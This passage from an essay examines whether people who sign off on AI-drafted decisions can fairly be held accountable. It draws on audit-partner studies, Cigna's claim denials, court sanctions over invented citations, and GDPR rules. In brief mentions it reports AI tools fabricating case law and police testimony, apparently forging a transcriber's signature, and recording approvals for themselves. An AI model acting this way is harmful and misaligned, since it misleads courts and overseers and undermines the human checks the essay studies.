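The two American results are easy to reconcile. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audits improved in the first year of the rule. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether audits improved more where the rule applied, which is a better way to tell whether the rule itself made a difference. According to Virginia Tech's *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation*, they were "unable to detect a significant change" that they could attribute to it. They told CPA Practice Advisor (2019) that better technology and regulatory oversight may have raised quality in general. The abstract of their paper, *What's in a Name?*, leaves room for immediate effects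 on specific aspects of audit quality and in specific settings.

The gap between the British and American results is harder to explain. A British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner is named in a form on the regulator's website, which is probably less personal. American partners may also have had less room to improve. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) recounts that opponents of the American rule argued that partners already faced strict internal controls and outside oversight. The British rule also came in during the financial crisis, when auditors everywhere had reasons to be careful. The comparison with other countries corrects for this only if the crisis affected their auditors in the same way.

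The Dutch study counts against a simple explanation based on signatures. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues found no substantial change when partners had to sign the report, as in Britain, even though the Netherlands had no tradition of doing so. Together, the studies suggest that adding a name has a small effect on average, and may have none where oversight is already strong.

Some of the measured improvement may also be caution. Auditors have to warn readers when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors gave more of these warnings after the American rule, and that more of the warnings were false alarms, which can make it harder for healthy companies to borrow. Both increases are what one would expect if the named partners had lowered their threshold for warning, like the analyst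 who fears only missed threats.

Requiring a second person to check the work may be at least as effective as naming the person responsible for it. American auditing standards require a reviewer from outside the audit team to examine an audit before the firm issues its report. PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review* reports some evidence that audits improved after the current version of this standard took effect, while adding very few hours of work. This was the regulator's own before-and-after study, so general trends may again explain part of the improvement.

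### Executives who certify and managers who answer for a department

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify its accounts personally. A wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than an audit partner or a referee faces for a mistake. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act but relied more on other ways of managing their profits, such as cutting useful spending. The act also introduced new audit regulation and rules on internal controls, so nobody can tell how much the certification requirement contributed to either change.

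A month before Congress passed the act, the US financial regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no sign that share prices responded to these certifications. Investors may have learned nothing new from the oaths. Share prices cannot show whether the executives read the accounts more carefully before swearing to them.

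The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes each senior manager answerable for a defined part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that part, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system, because he had not made sure the bank properly supervised its supplier. This is process accountability, because managers are judged on whether they took reasonable steps, and it covers a whole system instead of single decisions.

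In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of surveyed firms said the Senior Managers and Certification Regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The Authority enforces the regime and supervises these firms, so they had little incentive to criticise it, and there was no comparison group. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority found that banks often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. The evaluations are fair evidence that managers know what they are accountable for, but neither measured whether managers catch more problems.

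### Signing at the top of the form

A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in rather than after. If that were true, an agency could improve its approvals by moving the signature line to the top of the screen. In 2020 the same researchers published several new experiments, including a large replication of one of the originals, and found no effect. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the data in the paper's field experiment on mileage reports to a car insurer. The journal retracted the paper that year.

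The retraction of the 2012 paper removes the best-known evidence that signing changes behaviour when nobody will ask questions later. It does not weaken the cockpit experiments or the audit studies, because they did not test the paper's claim about where on a form people sign.

### What an approver could do differently

Accountability can improve checking only if people can check more. Carcello and Li expected partners who felt more accountable to order more audit work, according to an excerpt in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, and the higher British fees are consistent with this. A partner can add a week to an audit and bill the client. If the benefits agency's approvers spent twice as long on each file, they would need twice the hours, with no client to bill for them. Greater fear of blame would then lead mainly to overtime, a backlog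 or more refusals to sign.

Partners also sign relatively few reports, and a bad audit may be discovered when the company fails. The agency's approvers each sign about 1,900 decisions a month, and most of their mistakes are never discovered. So even if the signature did cause the British result, that result is a poor guide to what a signature adds at the agency.

The conditions that Lerner and Tetlock identified are easier to apply here, and they do not depend on punishment. The agency could draw 1% of signed decisions at random each month, about 94, and ask the approver to explain each one to an experienced referee from another office. Approvers would know about the interviews before they open a file, but not which files will be drawn or what the other referee thinks of the draft. At 15 minutes each, the interviews would take about 23 hours a month of approvers' time and the same of referees'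 time. The questions would have to be about the case, such as why the approver believed the employer's date, because an approver could prepare for questions about the checklist without reading the file.

Nobody has shown that accountability makes people check AI drafts more carefully, but the agency could test it. It has only about five approvers, too few to compare two groups, so it could assign days at random and tell approvers each morning whether that day's files might lead to an interview. If planted errors made up 2% of the files, approvers would see about 187 a month, and the agency would need about four months to detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 50%. It would also have to count the correct decisions that approvers changed to wrong ones on each kind of day, or it could mistake nervousness for more careful checking.

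## Approvers who are blamed but cannot check

Even if accountability made the agency's approvers more careful, it could still be unfair to blame them for the errors they miss. Suppose a newspaper reports that the agency refused benefits to dozens of people under the repealed rule. The director can truthfully reply that a trained officer reviewed and signed every ruling. That reply draws public attention to five approvers, who did not choose the drafting tool, maintain the table of rules or decide that each file gets five minutes.

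### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full impact. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest person.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident, but kept the reactor running. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed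 the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Lowering the nose would have saved it, and the crew had about four minutes. But at the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

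Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does that and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only remaining part of the system that could have failed.

Her most recent case is from 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software did not recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while the software was driving. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at a phone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

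The operators did make mistakes in these cases, and Elish does not deny it, but she objects that public accounts tend to stop at those mistakes. She chose the three accidents to illustrate an idea, so they show that such blame occurs but not how often. She also writes about press coverage and public opinion in America, not legal liability.

Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the mid-1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation, so there was less opportunity to hastily blame operator error.

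People seem more willing to blame an operator who could, at least in theory, have prevented the harm. This is worrying for the agency's approvers, because an approver with a "refuse" button is in a position more like the pilots' than the technicians', even if a backlog of files makes the button almost useless.

### How an oversight rule can help a bad tool

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without correcting them.

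A legislator might object to the benefits agency buying a tool that gets 5% of cases wrong. The director answers that an officer will approve every ruling, and the legislature votes for the money. In the worked example, the approvers correct 20 of the 50 errors that reach them, so their approval helps, but much less than the legislator probably assumed. Without the promise of approval, the legislature might have asked for a better tool.

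Green adds that oversight rules move blame from vendors and agencies to frontline staff. For example, after a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false face-recognition match, people could blame the investigators' work instead of the decision to use the technology.

Part of the difficulty is workload. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the people who review Gmail account bans have many cases and a tight schedule. He doubts that better-designed oversight would be enough. The Los Angeles court study is a reason to be slightly less pessimistic, since students with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case caught most of the defects. Still, Green's argument establishes that nobody should count approval as a safeguard before measuring what it catches.

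### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

The best-documented case of apparently nominal approval comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system lists tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. A computer compares claims with the list, and if a claim does not match, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. The technology is much simpler than a language model, but the doctor has the same job as the agency's approver.

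ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, drew on internal records and the accounts of former employees. The former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total was about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at the agency's five minutes per file.

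Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. But according to the same records, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even a doctor who worked full time and did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each.

The important decisions came earlier, when Cigna chose what to put on the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a nerve-damage test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would let Cigna turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. After that, the signing doctor could have told a patient who asked about a refusal little more than that the diagnosis was not on the list, while whoever approved the list could have explained why.

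Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after claiming $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna had called the test medically unnecessary, and it rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna then paid.

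Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that nobody loses care, since the review happens after treatment. It also denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before approving a denial. It adds that the denial letters gave specific reasons and explained how to appeal.

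These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A doctor can compare a code with a policy in seconds without the patient's file, but the computer has already made that comparison, so repeating it can catch little except a computer fault. A doctor could add more by noticing that a patient needs a test the list does not allow, but the reason would usually be in the file.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, because they had not alleged enough facts to support it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Three of the six patients could continue with other claims, for unfair competition or for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to run a benefit plan in its members' interest). The judge allowed this because Cigna's own rules call for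 a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

One of the three plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which did not affect the other two. Both sides were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a March 2027 deadline for arguments on whether the two remaining patients may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. As of that filing, the court had not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

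The California lawsuit names Cigna but no individual doctor, so any damages would come from the company. The doctors still bear some of the public blame, because their names were on the letters and ProPublica published several of them.

### When blaming an approver is fair

An approver deserves blame for a missed error only if a careful person in the same position would have caught it and stopped the ruling. To catch the error, the approver must know the law and the tool's usual mistakes, and must have access to the evidence that reveals the error and time to read it. To stop the ruling, the approver must have the power to refuse it without being punished. These conditions must hold for the whole queue, because an approver who is free to spend an hour on any one file still cannot spend an hour on each of 1,900.

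| Condition | How the agency could break it | What happened in a reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | Nobody tells approvers that the tool often errs on seasonal workers | Two of the Air France pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft |
| Access to evidence | The screen shows the draft but not the employer's letter | Operators at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the water level |
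| Time | Approvers get one minute per file | Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim |
| Power to refuse without penalty | Every refusal counts against a monthly target | Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards on their speed |
| Workload within capacity | The number of drafts doubles but the staff does not | One Cigna doctor reportedly denied 121,000 claims in two months |

The evidence for the fourth condition is the weakest, because ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished slow doctors. Doctors can still tell from a scorecard on speed that their employer wants them to work fast.

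An agency can test whether its approvers really have the power to refuse by having one reject a dummy ruling and seeing whether the letter goes out anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from an "effective gate", where a rejection stops the change from going ahead.

The conditions can hold for one error in a file and fail for another. It is fair to ask an approver with five minutes and access to the employer's letter why they missed a wrong date in the cook's case. Blaming the same approver for missing the repealed rule is fair only if the agency expects approvers to follow changes in the law themselves and gives them time to do so.

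When a condition fails, responsibility for the error moves to whoever could have supplied what was missing, usually a manager. But an approver who signs "I have reviewed this file" without opening it has made a false statement and should answer for it. How harshly to judge them depends on the consequences they would have faced for refusing to sign.

### Fewer files and a limit on the queue

Meeting these conditions for every output is expensive, so the usual first step is to sort outputs by risk. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan advise companies to ask where an AI system makes decisions with financial, legal or health consequences. A chatbot that tells customers where to find a form needs only occasional oversight, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person. Dinstein and Kim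 also advise deciding what the person will do before choosing one, since checking accuracy requires knowing the subject and checking legal compliance requires knowing the rules.

The agency could have approvers read only refusals, which can leave a person without an income. Suppose a quarter of the accepted decisions, 2,340 a month, are refusals, and they include 40 of the 50 wrong decisions. The approvers' 780 hours would then allow 20 minutes per file instead of five. If the extra time raised detection from 40% to 60%, they would correct 24 wrongful refusals a month instead of 16. However, ten wrong payments would go out each month instead of six, and the state may later demand that money back.

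Staff can monitor the unread payments by checking a random sample. A sample of 300 would probably contain none of the ten errors, but if a software update raised the error rate to 3%, staff would almost certainly see the increase in the sample.

Limiting how many drafts each approver receives protects approvers when the workload next increases. The software could give each approver only as many drafts as they have time to check, and not let them sign drafts in batches. If the number of drafts doubled, half would wait in a queue that the director can see, instead of taking effect with signatures from approvers who had no time to check them. The delay would hurt claimants, some of whom have no other income, so the director would have to hire more people or sort the files more strictly. A timer that blocks the signature for five minutes is a poor substitute, because an approver can open a file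 and do something else until the time is up.

### Planted errors as a test of the job

The agency can measure what share of errors its approvers catch by planting known errors in the outputs they review, because a random sample contains too few real errors for a reliable measurement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example about AI judges that applies equally to people. If 20 outputs in 1,000 are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

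If planted errors make up 2% of the files, each of the agency's five approvers would see about 37 a month. An approver who catches 15 of them has a measured catch rate of about 40%, with a margin of roughly 15 points either way. That is too imprecise to rank the approvers, but it is enough to identify one who signs without reading, because an approver with a true catch rate of 40% would almost never miss all 37.

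Comparing detection rates by kind of error is more useful. If approvers catch most planted wrong dates but no planted repealed rules, the problem is probably the table they rely on, not their diligence. The agency should then correct the table and stop treating approvers' signatures as evidence about the law. If detection falls at the end of the month, when the queue is longest, the workload is too high. Planted errors can thus protect approvers, provided the agency doesn't use them mainly as another way to rate performance.

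### Four human decisions in checking research

Most approvers enter the process at the end. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, published in November 2026, sets out a framework that spreads human decisions over the whole process. It responds to the volume of AI-produced research, such as the 719 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, which were more than any group of referees could read in a reasonable time. About 42% of the manuscripts' main results had formal versions in Lean.

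The researcher makes the first decision before any checking, by stating the claims, what would count as success and how to read any ambiguous terms. Several different kinds of tools then check each claim separately, and the AI translates what each tool checked into plain language. For the second decision, the researcher compares these translations with what they intended. An AI auditor then lists every mismatch between the claims and the checks. Third, the researcher decides whether to retry each mismatched check, accept it with a label, change the claim openly or give up on it. Fourth, the researcher accepts or rejects the results and confirms the record of who decided what.

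A small example shows why the second decision needs a person. The input claimed that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of at least zero, is 0.37. The system treated this as two claims, that the value is exactly 0.37 and that it rounds to 0.37. The true value is 1/e, or about 0.368, so two of the three tools refuted the first claim and proved the second, but only the researcher knew which one the paper was supposed to make.

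This arrangement meets the conditions for fair blame much better than a signature at the end does. Researchers answer for choices they understand and control, and leave the algebra to the tools. The benefits agency could do the same when a case depends on whom to believe. The tool would draft one ruling assuming the cook is telling the truth and another assuming the employer is, and the referee, who heard both people, would choose between them.

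The evidence for the framework is thin, however. The example covered two claims and stopped before the audit, and nobody has tested the method outside mathematics. The same AI wrote the input for all three tools, so it could misread a claim in the same way three times. The claim would then look clean, and people following the framework would give it less attention.

### What a signature vouches for

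The framework's record lists each point where the human changed the AI's course and each point where the AI changed the human's. Either count may be zero. The record gives no overall percentage for the AI's share, because a single correction and a thousand lines of code are not comparable. A similar record at the agency could show which documents the approver opened, which facts they compared and what they changed. It would let a careful approver prove that the error was not visible in anything they could open.

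The signature should be equally specific. The cook's ruling might carry this statement instead of "reviewed and approved": "I read the employer's letter and the hearing notes, and they support the dates and the reason for leaving. I did not check the payment calculation. For the law in force I relied on the agency's table." The official who maintains the table would sign for it separately and give the date of its last update. If the rule turned out to have been repealed, the cook's lawyer would know to ask that official.

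Such statements could turn into disclaimers, with each person excluding whatever might cause trouble. The agency can prevent this by listing everything a ruling depends on and delaying the ruling until each item has a name beside it. A manager could also sign for the approvers' working conditions by stating how many files each approver had that month and how much time they had for them.

### Accountability above the approver

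Green would go further and replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it in the decision at all and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. Under this rule, the director could not reassure the legislator just by promising human approval, and would have to present a trial showing that approvers catch 40% of the errors.

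Some financial regulators are moving in a similar direction. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. The Senior Managers Regime already gives British banks a structure for this.

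Holding a senior manager responsible for the error rate is usually fairer than holding an approver responsible, because the manager can order an audit, limit the volume, hire approvers or replace the vendor. But the five conditions apply to managers too. If the agency's director signs a five-year contract for the drafting tool and then appoints a "head of AI accountability" with no budget for audits and no authority to switch the tool off, the appointee becomes another crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they have little power to prevent.

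## What laws and professional rules ask of the approver

The law partly determines whether an approver with five minutes per file is accountable for a missed error. Some rules make whoever signs a document responsible for its contents. Others give people the right to have a human decide their case, or require an organisation to appoint competent people to oversee an AI system. Newer rules cover the companies that develop the most capable models.

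### Signing a court filing

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant without one, to sign every motion or similar paper in a federal civil case. According to *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025), whoever presents the paper certifies it to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This certification covers, among other things, that the legal arguments have a basis in law and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The duty is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

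Someone who signs a court paper without checking it can be penalized even if they honestly believe it is correct. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a publisher had planted small errors in its trade directories and accused a competitor of copying ten of them. A judge's clerk spent an hour phoning the listed businesses and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a penalty against the publisher, which had signed the court papers without making those calls.

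Rule 11 requires a named person to sign. In 1989 the Supreme Court held, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, that courts could use the rule to penalise only that person, and not the law firm, because the duty to check was personal. A 1993 amendment lets courts penalise anyone responsible for a violation and normally makes the firm jointly responsible.

The first widely known case about a language model was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, wrote a brief with ChatGPT's help, and six of the cases it cited did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found bad faith, based on "acts of conscious avoidance and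 false and misleading statements to the Court", according to the ruling as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The lawyers had made their position much worse by how they acted after the airline reported that it could not find the cases.

### More than 2,000 decisions about invented material

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill. The law firm Covington (2026) put the total at more than 1,600 in June. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Another 885 American entries involve people who represented themselves.

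Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, because Charlotin's database mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It leaves out every false citation that nobody noticed. The increase also doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful, since more of them use AI and more opponents now know to look for its mistakes.

Most of the lawyers got off lightly. Of the 587 American entries that involve one, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000. At least 313 therefore record neither. The penalties in some of the better-known recent cases, as Vaquill describes them, varied widely:

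| Case | Penalty | What the court objected to or noted |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026) | $110,204.38, the largest in the American entries | The filers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, February 2026) | $2,500 | The penalty would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming |
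| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, June 2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer and six months' suspension from that court | An admission and apology in the motion to correct the errors might have reduced the penalty |

These courts paid close attention to how lawyers behaved after someone found the error. That gives lawyers a reason to admit errors quickly, but only a weak reason to check before signing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) was harsher. It reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from a case and referred them to the state bar. Judge Anna Manasco observed that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer such cases to cite.

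Courts have treated firms more gently than the rule's text suggests. The Alabama court did not sanction the lawyers' firm, Butler Snow. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 personally. The court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Sparing the firm rewards it for taking precautions, although they failed in this case, and leaves the whole penalty with the person who signed.

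A judge may be more lenient with a signer who had little time to check the work. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the brief's errors. He had received it too late to check it properly, though he could have refused to file it.

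The client can suffer as well. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. A client who loses this way may have known nothing about the citations. The lawyer fined by New Mexico's highest court had used ChatGPT in the appeal of a murder conviction, and ChatGPT had made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and wrong citations (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

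### Telling the signer what to check

Some courts have added rules about AI. Covington lists a certification that Judge Brantley Starr in Texas has required since 2023, as well as newer rules in New York and Florida. Florida's unusually exact rule requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but decided against it. Rule 11 already covers invented cases, so such rules mainly clarify what the signer must check.

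Software can check the first half of Florida's requirement by looking up each case in a database, but the second half is harder to check. In the case Brinsa describes, the cited decisions were real but the quotations from them were not. When somebody pointed this out, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions in place.

Lawyers also cannot rely on a research tool's reputation. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product made for the legal profession, and the Sixth Circuit held that the risk of errors remains even with such tools.

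A public body can't blame its software either, even when it signs nothing. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a case in which the US government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had classified something by viewpoint. The court rejected this argument and ruled against the government. In Sidley's summary, a decision-maker cannot choose a tool for a task and then avoid responsibility by blaming the tool. A court would probably also reject a claim by the benefits agency that the drafting tool, not the agency, had refused the cook.

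### A transcriber who never saw the transcript

A signature is useful only if the person named on the document signed it. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a self-represented father in Nova Scotia appealed an order on parenting time and child support. He had to file a trial transcript from a certified court reporter. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) reports that the father certified that he had ordered one from a transcription company and later filed a transcript. A lawyer for his former partner, Lynn Connors, noticed that it was incomplete, and the court gave him another chance.

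Connors compared the second transcript with one she had ordered herself and found 39 discrepancies. She contacted the transcriber whose name was on both versions, who said she had not prepared or certified either. The father admitted using several AI tools and giving them access to the case files on his computer. He claimed that one of the tools had copied the certification and the transcriber's signature from a genuine transcript without his knowledge.

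On 12 August 2026 the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the order was right. Justice Robin Gogan called the filings "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and noted that the father had apologised only after he was caught. He had known he was breaking the rules, and Gogan considered his reasons irrelevant.

LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, concludes that lawyers now have to check their opponents' documents as well as their own. The false certification failed only because Connors paid for a second transcript and phoned the transcriber. It would have been more likely to succeed against someone without a lawyer. The benefits agency could face a similar problem, because a drafting tool with access to old rulings could copy a referee's signature along with the layout. The agency could guard against this by having its software add an approver's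 name only after that approver has logged in and signed.

Other courts place the duty differently. An Indiana judge, Paul Felix, found likely AI errors in an official transcript in July 2026 and warned that court reporters must proofread their work, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*. In December the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law does not require a certified reporter to prepare the transcript of a deposition (a witness's testimony before trial). ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) reports that a trial court had thrown out a transcript made with the software Skribe.ai, and that Texas courts may not ban such software altogether. The Texas and Nova Scotia rulings don't conflict, because the father's offence was pretending that a certified transcriber had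 done the work.

### Signing off on code and research

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, since only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, add their own line and take full responsibility for the contribution. An approval that a coding tool records for itself, as Farrag and Saber found that Cursor can do, would not substitute for that person's sign-off.

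The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works. Submitters must also review the code, but the line can't show that they read any of it. Contributors are also supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line when AI helped, and the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* (2026) patch simplified its format in July. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them.

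If a faulty change gets into the kernel, developers usually fix or remove it. The contributor pays no fine, and the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty to users. Maintainers will stop accepting code from a developer who repeatedly submits bad work. That matters a lot to someone whose career depends on kernel work, but hardly at all to a stranger who submits one AI-written patch.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy. Human authors must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about it. They should also know which co-author is responsible for which part. A statistician on a paper with 30 authors can therefore fulfil this duty without being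 able to check the pathology.

Under a policy that the preprint server arXiv adopted in 2023, everyone who signs a paper as an author individually takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however they were generated. That prevents authors from blaming an AI tool or each other, but on a large paper no author could honestly claim to have checked everything. When an error gets through, the normal remedy is a correction or a retraction, and an author's employer may investigate if it suspects misconduct.

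### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents or if a law with suitable safeguards allows them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

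The word "solely" could have let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee click on every result. European regulators therefore ask whether a person's involvement was meaningful, and Rijo (2026) defines the limit the same way in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Under guidance the regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

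In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that left the final decision to a bank. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and the bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to meet the rule's requirements, since the bank didn't calculate the score and SCHUFA didn't refuse the loan.

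By the same reasoning, a court could treat a drafting tool's draft as the decision if referees almost always sign what the tool proposes. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations and the bank could not see the reasons behind the score, whereas a referee has the whole file.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber replied that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had.

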